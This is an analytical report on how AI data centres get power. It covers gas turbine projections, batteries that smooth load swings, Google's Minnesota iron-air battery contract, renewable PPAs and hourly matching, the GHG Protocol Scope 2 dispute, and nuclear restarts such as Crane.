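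A rough check against the satellite count of February 2026 suggests that the lower estimate of 15 GW by 2030 does not require construction to speed up. Completed plants in the sample had about 2.5 GW of capacity, and developers had begun work on another 10.5 GW. If all of that opens by 2030, the total will be 13 GW. The remaining 2 GW could come from plants outside the sample or from sites where work began later in 2026.

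To reach the upper figure, developers would have to keep breaking ground for several years at the pace seen between the two sets of images, 7 GW a year. The total would then reach 27 GW in early 2028, leaving less than three years to finish every plant. The turbine orders make this look optimistic. The IEA traced only about 5 GW of the 2025 US orders directly to data centres, and with a five-year wait, some of those turbines will not arrive before 2030. Developers could fill part of the gap with reciprocating engines, fuel cells, and turbines ordered earlier or bought from other owners.

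Later in 2026, Voltgrid News reported that the Southaven permit clears the way for 1.2 GW of permanent turbines. This one plant would account for 8% of the IEA's lower estimate. The temporary turbines being replaced had a larger capacity, but they will be gone well before 2030 and so won't count towards that year's total. The TVA link may also lead xAI to run the permanent turbines less than it planned. On this evidence, the lower half of the IEA's range is more likely than the upper half. To reach a total near 27 GW, developers would have to finish plants about as fast as they start them, which they had not yet managed when the IEA last counted.

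## Batteries in and beside data centres

Gas plants and local grids struggle to supply AI servers because the servers' power use can change by half its maximum in less than a second. Developers are installing batteries to absorb these changes. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of such batteries by 2030, up from around 5 GW in 2025, and thinks they could also support the grid. Google has agreed to pay for a much larger battery elsewhere on the grid, meant to store wind and solar power for days.

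### Why the load swings

A conventional data centre runs thousands of unrelated tasks, so some draw more power while others draw less, and the total stays fairly steady. In AI training, by contrast, thousands of chips work on a single calculation. Each chip computes its own part, then exchanges results with the others before the next step begins. Chips draw close to full power while they compute and much less while they exchange data or wait. Because they do this at the same time, the load of the whole cluster rises and falls. According to Spencer and colleagues, these swings last from microseconds to several minutes and also occur when people use finished models.

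The firm Elevate Energy Consulting documented a block of AI training servers whose load rose from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. Swings of tens of megawatts, around half of rated capacity, have also occurred in under a second. At a site that runs several separate jobs, some of the swings would cancel out, so its total load should vary less than that of a single block. This smoothing does not occur when a site devotes all its chips to one training run.

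The swings are growing in absolute size as chipmakers design racks that draw more power. A rack of Nvidia's Ampere generation, from 2020, had 32 chips of about 400 watts each and drew around 13 kilowatts (kW). A Blackwell rack has 72 chips of 1,000 watts each and draws 130 kW, including its other processors and networking equipment. Nvidia has announced 600 kW racks for its Rubin generation, and the IEA expects 1,000 kW racks to follow. When a rack's power use falls by half, the drop is 6.5 kW for Ampere and 300 kW for Rubin.

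If nothing absorbs these swings, they can damage equipment inside the data centre and strain onsite generators. They can also destabilise the local grid's voltage and distort the smooth wave of its alternating current, which may overheat other customers' motors and transformers. The danger is greatest where data centres cluster. Grid operators have therefore begun to publish limits on how fast a large load may change.

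Operators can also smooth the load with software, for example by giving idle chips pointless calculations so that their power use never drops. The industry calls this "compute burn". If a 1 GW site would otherwise spend half its time at full load and half at 500 MW, keeping it at full load all year would waste about 2.2 TWh. That electricity would cost around USD 130 million at the USD 60 per MWh that large customers pay in the cheapest US states, and storage avoids most of this waste.

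### How much storage a swing requires

Suppose the load of a 1 GW site alternates every second between 1,000 MW and 500 MW. If the grid supplies a steady 750 MW, storage must deliver 250 MW for one second and absorb 250 MW during the next. Each swing involves 250 megajoules, or about 69 kilowatt-hours (kWh), which is roughly what an electric car's battery holds. The equipment must therefore be very powerful but needs to store very little energy.

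Slower changes need more stored energy. When a training run starts, the load might jump by 500 MW and stay there. If the grid operator lets the site raise its demand by only 50 MW a minute, storage supplies the whole 500 MW at first and steadily less over the next ten minutes. For a jump of *P* megawatts and a limit of *r* megawatts a minute, the energy required is *P*² ÷ 2*r*. In this example, that is 2,500 megawatt-minutes, or about 42 MWh. A gas plant that could change its output by 500 MW a minute would reduce the requirement to about 4 MWh.

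| Task at a 1 GW site | Power of the storage | Energy delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing a 500 MW swing every second | 250 MW | 0.07 MWh |
| Spreading a 500 MW jump over ten minutes | 500 MW | 42 MWh |
| Running the whole site for four hours | 1,000 MW | 4,000 MWh |
| Running the whole site for 100 hours | 1,000 MW | 100,000 MWh |

These figures exclude losses. The last task requires more than a million times as much energy as the first, so no single technology suits them all.

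Capacitors handle the fastest swings, which last milliseconds. They store electric charge without a chemical reaction and can absorb and release it extremely quickly. They also protect the batteries, which wear out with frequent charging and discharging. The load in the first example goes through 43,200 cycles a day.

Lithium-ion batteries can supply power for seconds to hours. Small ones sit in the racks, and larger ones form part of the uninterruptible power supply. Separate battery systems, often in containers outside the building, can smooth longer swings in power, run the site while a gas turbine starts, or supply the grid. MIT Technology Review reported in October that few of the large lithium-ion batteries in use are designed to run for longer than four to six hours, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). Running longer requires more cells made from costly metals, so developers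 are trying cheaper materials for storage that lasts days, even if the resulting batteries are bulky and waste more electricity.

The shift to 800-volt direct current in new AI data centres should make storage easier to add. Batteries and capacitors supply direct current, so on a direct-current system their power goes through fewer conversions on its way to the chips. Doubling the standard 400 volts also halves the current for the same power, so a cable can have a quarter of the cross-section with the same losses.

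### The record battery contract

The IEA reported in April that a data centre operator had recently signed an agreement for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous record-holder. It did not name the companies, but it almost certainly meant a Minnesota project that Google and the utility Xcel Energy announced on 24 February 2026, with batteries from the US company Form Energy. The date and customer match, and Xcel called the project the largest by energy capacity announced anywhere to date, according to Utility Dive. Google is the first hyperscaler to contract for Form's technology, according to Fortune (2026).

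The Minnesota project's record comes from how long its battery can run. The battery is designed to deliver 300 MW for 100 hours, or 30 GWh. A lithium-ion battery of the same power that ran for four to six hours would hold 1.2 to 1.8 GWh.

Xcel wants the battery for winter periods when heavy cloud and very little wind last for several days, which has little to do with swings in the power use of Google's servers. It will put the battery on its Upper Midwest grid, in one place or several, and does not plan to install any of it on Google's side of the meter, Utility Dive reported. The agreement also adds 1,400 MW of wind and 200 MW of solar power to the grid, according to Google's head of energy market innovation (Kobor, 2026, *Google is coming to Minnesota and advancing clean energy goals*). Utility Dive later reported that Xcel will build the wind and solar plants first to qualify for tax credits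 that are about to expire.

When Form's batteries discharge, oxygen from the air turns iron into rust and releases electrons. When they charge, an electric current turns the rust back into iron. Iron is cheap and plentiful, but Facilities Dive puts the round-trip efficiency of such batteries at only 40% to 50%. Delivering 30 GWh would therefore take 60 to 75 GWh of charging, or eight to ten days at 300 MW. Such losses would be hard to justify in a battery that cycled every day, but they matter much less if Xcel charges it with surplus wind power and empties it a few times each winter.

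Form declined to tell MIT Technology Review what its systems cost now but said it was aiming for USD 20 per kWh. At that price the Minnesota battery would cost USD 600 million, or USD 2,000 for each kilowatt of output. The IEA assumes USD 1,450 to 2,500 per kilowatt for gas turbines, depending on their size. Even at the same price, the two would not be equally useful, because the battery has to recharge after 100 hours while a turbine can keep running.

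The engineering evidence so far comes from a much smaller installation. Form told Energy-Storage.News that a pilot system in Cambridge, Minnesota, had run for more than 100 hours at its rated power, and that its essential functions had worked in sub-zero weather. This shows that the battery can discharge for that long, but not how it will hold up over years of use. The first commercial system, for the electricity supplier Great River Energy, has an output of 1.5 MW and is due in 2027. Xcel also has approval for a 10 MW battery beside a coal plant that it is closing. The Google project has 30 times the output of that battery and 200 times that of the Great River system.

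Form therefore has to learn to manufacture at scale while filling its largest order. Its West Virginia factory had been running for about two years by early 2026 and had made more than 100,000 electrodes. In August the company raised USD 750 million from investors (Bonner, 2026, *Iron-air US LDES startup Form Energy secures US$750 million Series G financing*). It expects to ship the first modules for Google by the end of 2028. The project is due to come online in phases until 2031, so some of the battery may not be working by the end of the decade even if the project stays on schedule.

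### Who pays for it

Google pays through a new Clean Energy Accelerator Charge. Xcel adds the wind, solar and battery capacity to its own system, and Google says it will cover all costs of its electric service so that none pass to local customers. The charge follows the structure of a tariff Google developed with the Nevada utility NV Energy. Google is also giving USD 50 million to Capacity*Connect, an Xcel programme that would place small batteries around the local distribution network.

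The contract runs for 15 years. Xcel filed it on 14 April with its regulator, the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission, which can approve, change or reject it. State law requires the utility to assign very large customers all the costs of serving them. On 1 October the state attorney general's office, which represents households and small businesses before the commission, argued that Xcel had not shown that the contract complies. Other customers could face billions of dollars in costs, according to the office's *Attorney General Ellison’s office raises concerns about energy costs and transparency* (2026).

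The attorney general's office sees the main risks after the 15-year contract ends, or sooner if Google leaves early (MPR News, 2026, *Ellison*). Xcel disagrees and says that large users must cover their own costs. According to a headline on an investment site, the deal would save Xcel's customers up to USD 1.5 billion over 15 years (Phillips, 2026, *Google Data Center Deal Will Save Xcel Energy Customers*). Both claims could be true, because the savings cover the contract term and much of the office's concern is about what follows it. Wind farms and power lines can last well beyond 15 years, and someone will have to pay any costs Xcel has not recovered by then.

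The risk that a customer leaves early is the easier one to cover. Fresh Energy's *Regulatory Update* (2026) reports that in May the commission approved general terms for Xcel's large customers, including a 15-year minimum contract and a fee for leaving early. The fee does not cover costs that remain after a customer completes its full term.

Outsiders cannot check either side's figures. The attorney general's office complained that Xcel had blacked out almost all the dollar figures for potential effects on other customers. In a separate filing, Xcel Energy (2026) classed an entire amendment to the agreement as a trade secret and asked the commission to show it only to government agencies.

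The data centre may also arrive late. It had been on hold for months because of a lawsuit by the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy, which argued that the original environmental review left out basic information such as the site's size and energy use. On 28 October Pine Island's city council approved a settlement that requires a new review under state supervision. Construction cannot go ahead until the city and the state's pollution agency approve a plan to limit the project's effects, according to MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026). The settlement does not directly stop Xcel from building the battery elsewhere, but the utility would have little reason to order it before knowing whether the customer meant to pay for it will come.

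### Can data centres install 20 to 25 GW by 2030?

The Minnesota battery would not count towards the IEA's estimate, which covers batteries installed at data centres. It also leaves out uninterruptible power supplies, whose worldwide capacity the IEA expects to grow by more than 100 GW by 2030. The capacity of the larger, longer-running systems it does count would have to grow by 32% to 38% a year to get from 5 GW to 20 or 25 GW.

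Data centres would add 15 to 20 GW of batteries worldwide in five years, which is fast but well within what the battery industry can deliver. The US Department of Energy expected 24.3 GW of new batteries in the United States in 2026 alone, Fortune reported. For gas turbines, by contrast, data centres have to compete with utilities for a few years' worth of factory output.

The estimate also fits the size of the swings in load. In the IEA's Base Case, AI-focused data centres use around 465 TWh in 2030, an average of 53 GW. If they run at 70% of capacity, as the IEA assumes in its cost calculations, their capacity is about 76 GW. Batteries of 20 to 25 GW would then provide 260 to 330 MW for each gigawatt of capacity, slightly more than the 250 MW needed to smooth a swing of half the load. The total could be lower if capacitors and uninterruptible power supplies do most of the smoothing, or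 if construction of other data centres slows. Stricter limits from grid operators would raise it. The IEA's range looks reasonable, and more reliable than its range for onsite gas.

These batteries are less certain to help the grid. Spencer and colleagues expect 10 to 12 GW of them in the United States by 2030, compared with more than 90 GW of utility-scale batteries connected to the grid. Data-centre batteries could supply power during peak demand, or respond within moments when a power plant fails. The IEA says they could become an important grid asset "if the incentives are right".

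Smoothing takes up a battery's power even though it uses little of its energy. A 300 MW battery with four hours of storage holds 1,200 MWh. Smoothing the one-second swing at a 1 GW site would use less than 0.01 per cent of that energy, but it would take 250 MW of the battery's output at every peak, leaving only 50 MW for the grid. The owner could free more by adding capacitors, buying a larger battery or pausing the training run, but will also want to keep some charge for outages.

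Grid operators therefore have to offer something that outweighs that inconvenience. They can pay for the service or connect flexible sites sooner, and earlier connection is likely to be the stronger incentive for a developer who is losing revenue while waiting. Operators also need to know how much power a site will reserve for its own use, because they cannot rely on a battery that may be in use when they need it.

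### Dependence on China

China has around 99% of the world's manufacturing capacity for lithium iron phosphate batteries, by far the most common lithium-ion type for stationary storage. Sodium-ion batteries may later be used for some of the same purposes, but almost all the factories that make them are also in China. The electronics that connect batteries to chips also depend on Chinese materials. Spencer and colleagues give the following shares.

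| Component | Purpose in an AI data centre | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium iron phosphate batteries | Smoothing the load and backup | About 99% of manufacturing capacity |
| Gallium nitride electronics | Lowering the voltage for racks and chips | 99% of refined gallium |
| Silicon carbide electronics | Converting grid power to 800-volt direct current | About 50% of supply |
| Ferrite cores | Magnetic parts of solid-state transformers | About 60% of the market |

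Solid-state transformers use semiconductors to change voltage and control the flow of power more precisely than ordinary transformers do. They need about 70% less material, so they could eventually ease the transformer shortage. But large ones are not yet commercially available, and adopting them would shift some demand from scarce steel to silicon carbide and ferrite.

Governments have already imposed trade restrictions on batteries, their components and the minerals used in power electronics, according to the IEA. Unlike a cut in gas supplies, an export ban would mainly affect new data centres, which would face delays or higher prices. Batteries already installed would continue to work for years. For short-term backup, operators could return to the lead-acid batteries they used before lithium-ion became common, but these take up more space and wear out sooner.

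New factories outside China would reduce the risk, though they would have to compete with very cheap Chinese products. The leading US producer of silicon carbide went bankrupt in 2025 after Chinese rivals grew rapidly and pushed down prices. Form's iron-air batteries come from West Virginia and use a common metal, so they offer an alternative for storage that lasts days. Data centres will still depend mainly on Chinese lithium-ion batteries in 2030 to handle swings in AI loads over seconds and minutes.

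## Contracts for wind and solar power

Under its Minnesota agreement, Google pays for wind and solar farms as well as a battery. Technology companies were buying renewable power this way long before turbines and grid connections became scarce, mainly to fix their electricity costs and meet climate targets. They usually sign power purchase agreements (PPAs) at a set price, often for 10 to 20 years. A PPA can get a new plant built, but it does not shorten a data centre's wait for a grid connection. The plant may also be far from the data centre, or produce most of its electricity when the data centre needs it least.

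### How a PPA works

In a physical PPA, the company buys the actual electricity. The wind or solar farm feeds power into the grid at an agreed point, where the company or its supplier takes ownership and arranges delivery. Both sides normally have to be in the same electricity market. Nobody can direct a particular wind farm's electricity to a particular building, so the servers run on whatever mix the grid carries at that moment.

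Under a financial PPA, also called a virtual PPA, the generator sells its output on the wholesale market instead of delivering it to the data centre company. The company buys power from its usual supplier, and the two settle the difference between the market price and the price they agreed. For an agreed price *K*, a market price *p* and an output *Q*, the company pays the generator (*K* − *p*) × *Q*. If the agreed price is USD 50 per MWh and the market price is USD 35, the company pays the generator USD 15 per MWh. If the market price is USD 70, the generator pays the company USD 20 per MWh, so the generator ends up with USD 50 per MWh in both cases.

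Banks lend against that steady income. A 200 MW solar farm that averages 25% of its capacity produces about 438,000 MWh a year, so a contract at USD 50 per MWh gives it almost USD 22 million in annual revenue whatever happens to power prices. Without the contract, the owner would depend on market prices, which fall around midday because all solar farms produce at the same hours. The technology company takes on that risk and can bear it more easily than a small developer.

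The buyer usually also receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour, which lets it claim the renewable generation as its own. The claim is strongest when the contract pays for a plant that nobody would otherwise have built. A PPA with a wind farm that has run for ten years adds little new generation, and so do "unbundled" certificates, which companies buy separately from electricity.

### How much data centres have contracted

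Data centre companies signed power purchase agreements for more than 40 TWh of renewable electricity in 2025, according to Spencer and colleagues. Producing that much in a year takes about 13 GW of wind farms running at 35% of capacity, or 18 GW of solar farms at 25%. The United States accounted for around 40% of the total. Europe accounted for nearly 15 TWh, ten times as much as in 2021.

The technology sector signed around 40% of all corporate renewable power purchase agreements (PPAs) worldwide in 2025. Over the past five years, data centres accounted for about 65% of the volume in the United States, more than 30% in Europe and about 20% elsewhere.

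The IEA expects contracted renewable electricity to equal half of commercial data centres' demand by 2027, up from less than 20% in 2021. Commercial data centres are those run by hyperscalers and by companies that rent out server space. The figure excludes server rooms that other businesses run for themselves, so the share for all data centres would be lower.

Even at the 2025 rate, contracts are not keeping up with growth. Data centre consumption rose by about 70 TWh that year, and in the Base Case it rises by an average of 93 TWh a year until 2030. To cover all of the increase, companies would have to sign contracts for more than twice as much electricity each year as they did in 2025.

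### What will generate the electricity in 2030

Spencer and colleagues distinguish the "financial" electricity mix, which companies buy through contracts, from the physical mix that supplies their data centres. They project the following physical supply for 2030.

| Source | Generation for data centres in 2030 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables | About 360 TWh | More than a third |
| Natural gas | About 340 TWh | Around 30% |
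| Coal | About 200 TWh | About 20% |
| Nuclear | Nearly 120 TWh | Just over 10% |

Total generation is slightly above 1,000 TWh, compared with consumption of 950 TWh. Losses in power lines and transformers probably explain most of the difference. Renewable generation grows by more than 200 TWh, and gas generation more than doubles. Nuclear output for data centres rises from around 75 TWh. Coal remains important mainly because of China.

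The renewable figure includes hydropower dams and wind farms that would supply the grid even without a contract from a technology company. It therefore does not measure what PPAs have achieved, and some of the plants financed by PPAs supply other customers. Even within one country, the mix of power that data centre operators contract for can differ greatly from the mix their data centres use. Data centre operators sign most of the renewable PPAs in the United States, but the IEA's November Outlook projects that gas will provide most of the electricity for data centres there by 2030.

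### Matching over a day and hour by hour

Companies that claim to run on 100% renewable power usually mean that they contracted as much renewable electricity over a year as they consumed, which is called annual matching. Hourly matching compares the two amounts in each hour, so a surplus in one hour cannot offset a shortfall in another. The matched share is the smaller of the two amounts in each hour, added up over all hours and divided by total consumption.

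Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 MW and has contracts with a solar farm and a wind farm. The table shows one day in four-hour blocks, assuming steady output within each block.

| Hours | Consumption (MWh) | Solar (MWh) | Wind (MWh) | Matched (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–04:00 | 400 | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| 04:00–08:00 | 400 | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| 08:00–12:00 | 400 | 640 | 100 | 400 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 400 | 680 | 100 | 400 |
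| 16:00–20:00 | 400 | 160 | 140 | 300 |
| 20:00–24:00 | 400 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Whole day | 2,400 | 1,560 | 840 | 1,680 |

The two farms produce 2,400 MWh, as much as the data centre uses, so the company is fully matched over the day. Hour by hour, it is only 70% matched. Between 08:00 and 16:00 the farms produce 720 MWh more than the data centre uses, and during the other 16 hours the grid supplies the missing 720 MWh from other plants. With solar power alone and ten hours of daylight, the hourly match could not exceed 42%. Annual matching is looser than daily matching because surplus solar power in June can offset a shortfall in December.

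### Why the last hours are expensive

Spencer and colleagues cite the IEA's 2025 analysis, which found that portfolios of wind, solar and batteries can reach up to 80% hourly matching at broadly the same cost as annual matching. Getting close to 100% usually costs more, mainly because of the storage, but it leaves the buyer less exposed to swings in the market price.

In the example, a battery would have to deliver 240 MWh to raise the share from 70% to 80%. If it lost 15% of the energy, it would need about 280 MWh of the midday surplus, and it could repeat this on most days of the year. The company would also buy less evening power, which is often expensive. Covering the whole shortfall of 720 MWh would take almost 850 MWh of charging, which is more than the surplus, so the company would also have to contract for more wind or solar power.

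The hardest hours to cover come in the long winter lulls that Xcel's battery is meant for, and storage used only then sits idle for most of the year. If a battery costs USD 200 per kWh and lasts 15 years, each megawatt-hour of capacity costs about USD 13,300 a year before interest. That adds USD 44 to each megawatt-hour delivered if the battery is used 300 times a year, but USD 1,330 if it is used ten times. Companies can avoid some of this cost by buying hydropower, nuclear or geothermal power, or very cheap long-duration storage such as iron-air batteries.

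Google has pursued hourly matching for longer than most companies, but it matched only about 65% of its consumption with carbon-free power on an hourly basis in 2025, compared with 66% in 2024, according to *How AI quietly rewrote Big Tech's climate promises* (Cruz, 2026). This measure includes carbon-free electricity already in the local grid's mix, so the share from Google's contracts alone would be lower. Google's consumption was growing fast, so it had to add clean power nearly as quickly to keep the share almost level.

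### The Clean Transition Tariff

In many US states, a company cannot buy electricity directly from the generator it wants because a utility has a local monopoly on sales, and the utility's standard rates offer no way to pay extra for a particular new plant. Google ran into this problem in Nevada. An NV Energy executive recalled in the Department of Energy's *Nevada Utility and Google Strike Innovative Green Accord* (2024) that Google was planning a data centre in the south of the state and wanted something other than the usual service. The result was the Clean Transition Tariff, which Google and NV Energy first applied to a geothermal plant because it runs day and night.

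Fervo Energy, a geothermal developer, builds and operates a 115 MW plant, and NV Energy's subsidiary Sierra Pacific Power takes the plant's electricity into its system. Google pays Sierra a fixed rate for part of its supply from the plant, according to E&E News' *Google strikes deal for geothermal power*. NV Energy told regulators that the plant would not be built unless Google committed to covering its costs.

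Google also gets credits for the value of the power, according to C3 Newsmag, so its extra cost is the difference between the cost of the plant's power and what the utility would otherwise have paid for electricity. The actual rates are not public. If, for example, the plant's power cost USD 90 per MWh and was worth USD 60 to the utility, Google would pay the remaining USD 30. A 115 MW plant running 90% of the time produces about 0.9 TWh a year, so the premium would be about USD 27 million a year. That is a small sum for Google, but it could be enough to get a new technology financed.

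NV Energy's chief executive, Doug Cannon, said that other customers would not pay for the deal, according to ESG Today's *Google Rolls Out New Clean Energy Purchase Structure*. That depends largely on the credits. If regulators set them higher than the power is worth, other customers make up the difference.

The tariff has so far led to regulatory approvals but little electricity. Sierra filed its supply agreement with Google in June 2024, according to the American Public Power Association, and Nevada's regulators approved the tariff in March 2025 (RTO Insider, *Nev. Regulators Give Nod to NV Energy Clean Transition Tariff*, 2025). They also approved the Fervo deal. Google's geothermal supply in the state was to grow from 3.5 MW to 115 MW within six years of the 2024 announcement, according to Hi-Network's *Google teams up with NV Energy to boost geothermal power*, so the plant may not be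 complete until 2030. The existing supply comes from Fervo's pilot plant, which JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, dates to 2023, before the tariff existed. The tariff has been more useful as the model for Xcel's charge in Minnesota.

### The dispute over hourly accounting

Most large companies calculate their emissions under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of private standards that many official reporting rules draw on. Its Scope 2 category covers emissions from purchased electricity, which companies report in two ways. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grids where they operate. For the market-based figure, companies can deduct the renewable power they have under contract, which can bring the figure close to zero if that power matches their consumption over a year.

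GHG Protocol, the organisation behind the standard of the same name, has proposed allowing the deduction only for clean power generated in the same hour as the consumption and in a place from which it could plausibly reach the buyer. For unmatched hours, companies would use the emissions rate of electricity that nobody else has claimed, or a fossil-fuel rate where no such figure exists. If gas plants that emit 0.45 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh covered the gap in the example above, the data centre would report 324 tonnes for the day, compared with as little as zero under annual matching.

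According to STX Group's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 revision* (2026), supporters of the change want companies to spend money on clean power where and when the grid needs it. A company that already has plenty of solar power at noon would not lower its reported emissions by buying more, so it would have a reason to pay for batteries, night-time wind or geothermal plants instead.

Opponents reply that strict matching can do less for the climate. EKOenergy's *Alternative position Review Scope 2 Guidance 2025* cites IEA and Rocky Mountain Institute research in support. On a grid that burns coal at midday, for instance, the 720 MWh surplus in the example could replace coal power emitting about 0.9 tonnes per MWh. That would avoid almost 650 tonnes, twice what the gas plants emit at night. On a grid that already has to switch off solar panels at noon, the surplus would avoid no emissions. Annual matching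 can therefore work well in coal-heavy regions and badly in places that already have a lot of solar, and neither accounting rule captures this difference by itself.

Gavin McCormick of the nonprofit WattTime wants companies to receive credit for the emissions that their investments avoid, wherever they invest. This "consequential" approach would reward a company for investing in a solar farm on a coal-heavy grid even if it had no site there. GHG Protocol is reconsidering how to include the approach, according to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*. It is difficult to apply because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the investment, which can't be measured directly.

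Companies also object to the administrative work, and fear that stricter rules would discourage firms from buying clean power at all. Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric and others signed a letter warning that the rules would slow the corporate energy transition, according to Decarbon's *Apple, Amazon, Schneider Electric Warn GHG Protocol*. The proposal would exempt most organisations from hourly matching, let others use standard load profiles where they lack hourly data, and protect existing contracts (GHG Protocol, 2026, *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary*). The administrative objection is weaker for hyperscalers than for small firms. Google already tracks clean energy with hourly certificates and is expanding their use (Stauffer, 2026, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*).

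Only 22% of all respondents to the consultation, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured the proposal for hourly matching, Trellis reported, while nonprofits and academics were evenly divided. Nellissery and Todea (2026), in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, put the share with low or no support at 70%. Respondents chose to take part, and many of them would have to follow the rules, so the figures are more useful for understanding the politics than for judging which method is better for the climate.

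A working group planned to start on a compromise in September. GHG Protocol is also merging its standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. According to Terrascope, it aims to publish a draft in the second quarter of 2027 and the final text at the end of 2028, and the current rules apply until then. Companies can therefore keep using annual matching in their reports for at least two more years. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. Holder reported in late November that the initiative's guidance on validating 100% renewable targets could still change how companies describe their power (*Could new SBTi standards force corporates to overhaul their clean power claims?*, 2026).

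### Signings and climate targets in 2026

John Powers, a former Schneider Electric executive, told Trellis that fewer companies signed wind and solar PPAs in 2026. He blamed uncertainty about the accounting rules, as well as higher prices driven by demand from data centres. He was referring to the number of buyers, so the total volume contracted may not have fallen. The largest buyers can outbid the rest, and if they take projects that other companies would have financed anyway, their PPAs add less new generation than the contracted volumes suggest.

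Amazon is still signing large contracts. In November it announced four more wind and solar farms in India, which will add about 2 GW (Clancy, 2026, *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge*). Its carbon-free portfolio, which also includes nuclear and geothermal projects, exceeds 40 GW.

The companies' emissions have risen despite these purchases. The table shows the increases given in their latest reports, and Microsoft's report covers the year to June 2025.

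| Company | Change in total emissions | Climate targets in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +16% | Added a target for emissions per unit of electricity |
| Google | +25% | Kept its 2030 goal of hourly matching |
| Meta | +45% | Reconsidering its 2030 net-zero goal |
| Microsoft | +25% | Considering whether to delay or drop hourly matching |

The emissions totals also cover building materials, equipment and, at Amazon, deliveries, so electricity explains only part of the increases. Cruz noted that Microsoft attributed its increase mainly to new data centres and to a pause in its use of unbundled certificates. Giving up certificates raises a company's reported emissions even if its power supply does not change.

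In April the IEA cited the hourly targets of Google and Microsoft as a sign of momentum. Three weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reported that Microsoft might delay or abandon its 2030 target. Microsoft had made no final decision, and its spokesperson spoke only of keeping the annual goal, according to a reprint by EnergyNow (2026). *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reported that Meta's AI business has grown faster than the company assumed when it made its climate pledges. Meta has not said what it might change or when it will decide, according to *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (Barrett, 2026).

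Amazon says it has matched its annual consumption with renewable energy since 2023. Its new target is to cut emissions per megawatt-hour by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Thomas Day of the New Climate Institute, a research group, objected that the target does not require total emissions to fall. If Amazon's electricity use in 2030 is more than 2.9 times its 2019 level, it could meet the target and still emit more from electricity than in 2019. Outsiders cannot yet judge how demanding the target is, because Amazon has not published the 2019 figure.

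## Nuclear and geothermal contracts

Companies that want low-emissions power around the clock also sign contracts for nuclear and geothermal plants. Some of the nuclear contracts cover existing reactors, and others cover reactors not yet built. The geothermal contracts are much smaller. The table lists the main deals that Spencer and colleagues named in April 2026, with the latest reported stage of each.

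| Buyer | Supplier | Capacity | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Constellation, from Three Mile Island Unit 1 | About 835 MW | Environmental review finished in September 2026, restart planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Amazon | Talen Energy, from the Susquehanna plant | Up to 1,920 MW | Contract signed in 2025, reactors already running |
| Meta | Vistra, from existing reactors | Roughly 2 GW | Purchase announced by January 2026 |
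| Meta | Oklo, from new SMRs | Up to 1.2 GW | Agreement announced by January 2026 |
| Meta | TerraPower, from eight new Natrium plants | About 2.8 GW | Agreement announced by January 2026 |
| Data centres and other large users | Deep Fission, from new SMRs | 12.5 GW | Plan announced by January 2026 |
| Google | Ormat Technologies, geothermal | Up to 150 MW | PPA signed in 2026 |
| Meta | Sage Geosystems, next-generation geothermal | Up to 150 MW | PPA signed |

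### Power from existing reactors

Microsoft's contract, announced in 2024, is meant to restart Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which has been idle since 2019. The reactor stands next to the unit that partly melted down in 1979. Its owner, Constellation, has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center. US reactors typically average about 90% of their capacity, and at that rate Crane would produce around 6.6 TWh a year.

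No commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began to decommission it, according to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026). The US Department of Energy is lending up to USD 4.4 billion to restart Crane, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa, which have a combined capacity of 2.25 GW. All three closed before their licences expired, largely because their electricity seemed too expensive. Two now have contracts with technology companies that will pay a premium for carbon-free power.

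To restart a reactor, the owner must bring back trained staff, check and repair equipment that has stood idle for years, and obtain fuel. It must also persuade the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear safety, to restore the operating licence. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told the Associated Press that owners are not spending enough on safety. Most US plants date from between 1970 and 1990 and were designed for the natural disasters of that era, but climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. Duane Arnold shut two months early in 2020 because a windstorm damaged it.

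The NRC has found that restarting Crane would have no significant environmental impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Constellation has asked the regulator for an exemption and three licence amendments that would let the reactor run until April 2034, when its old licence would have ended. The company intends to seek an extension to 2054.

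For a time the grid connection looked like the bigger problem. An analysis by PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., suggested that Crane might not be connected until 2031, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026). Constellation then asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, to let Crane take 760 MW of grid rights from a plant in Philadelphia. FERC agreed, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). Constellation's chief executive, Joseph Dominguez, now expects the restart in the second half of 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. How much supply the region gains will depend partly on what happens to the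 Philadelphia plant.

Amazon's contract with Talen Energy is more than twice as large. It covers 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, also in Pennsylvania, or about 15 TWh a year at 90% of capacity. But Susquehanna was already supplying the grid, so the contract adds no electricity unless the money pays for upgrades or keeps the reactors running longer.

### The dispute over existing supply

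Critics argue that a technology company that buys the output of a running reactor takes that power from other customers. Those customers' suppliers then have to replace it, often with power from gas plants, and if nobody can build new plants quickly enough, prices rise for everyone on the grid.

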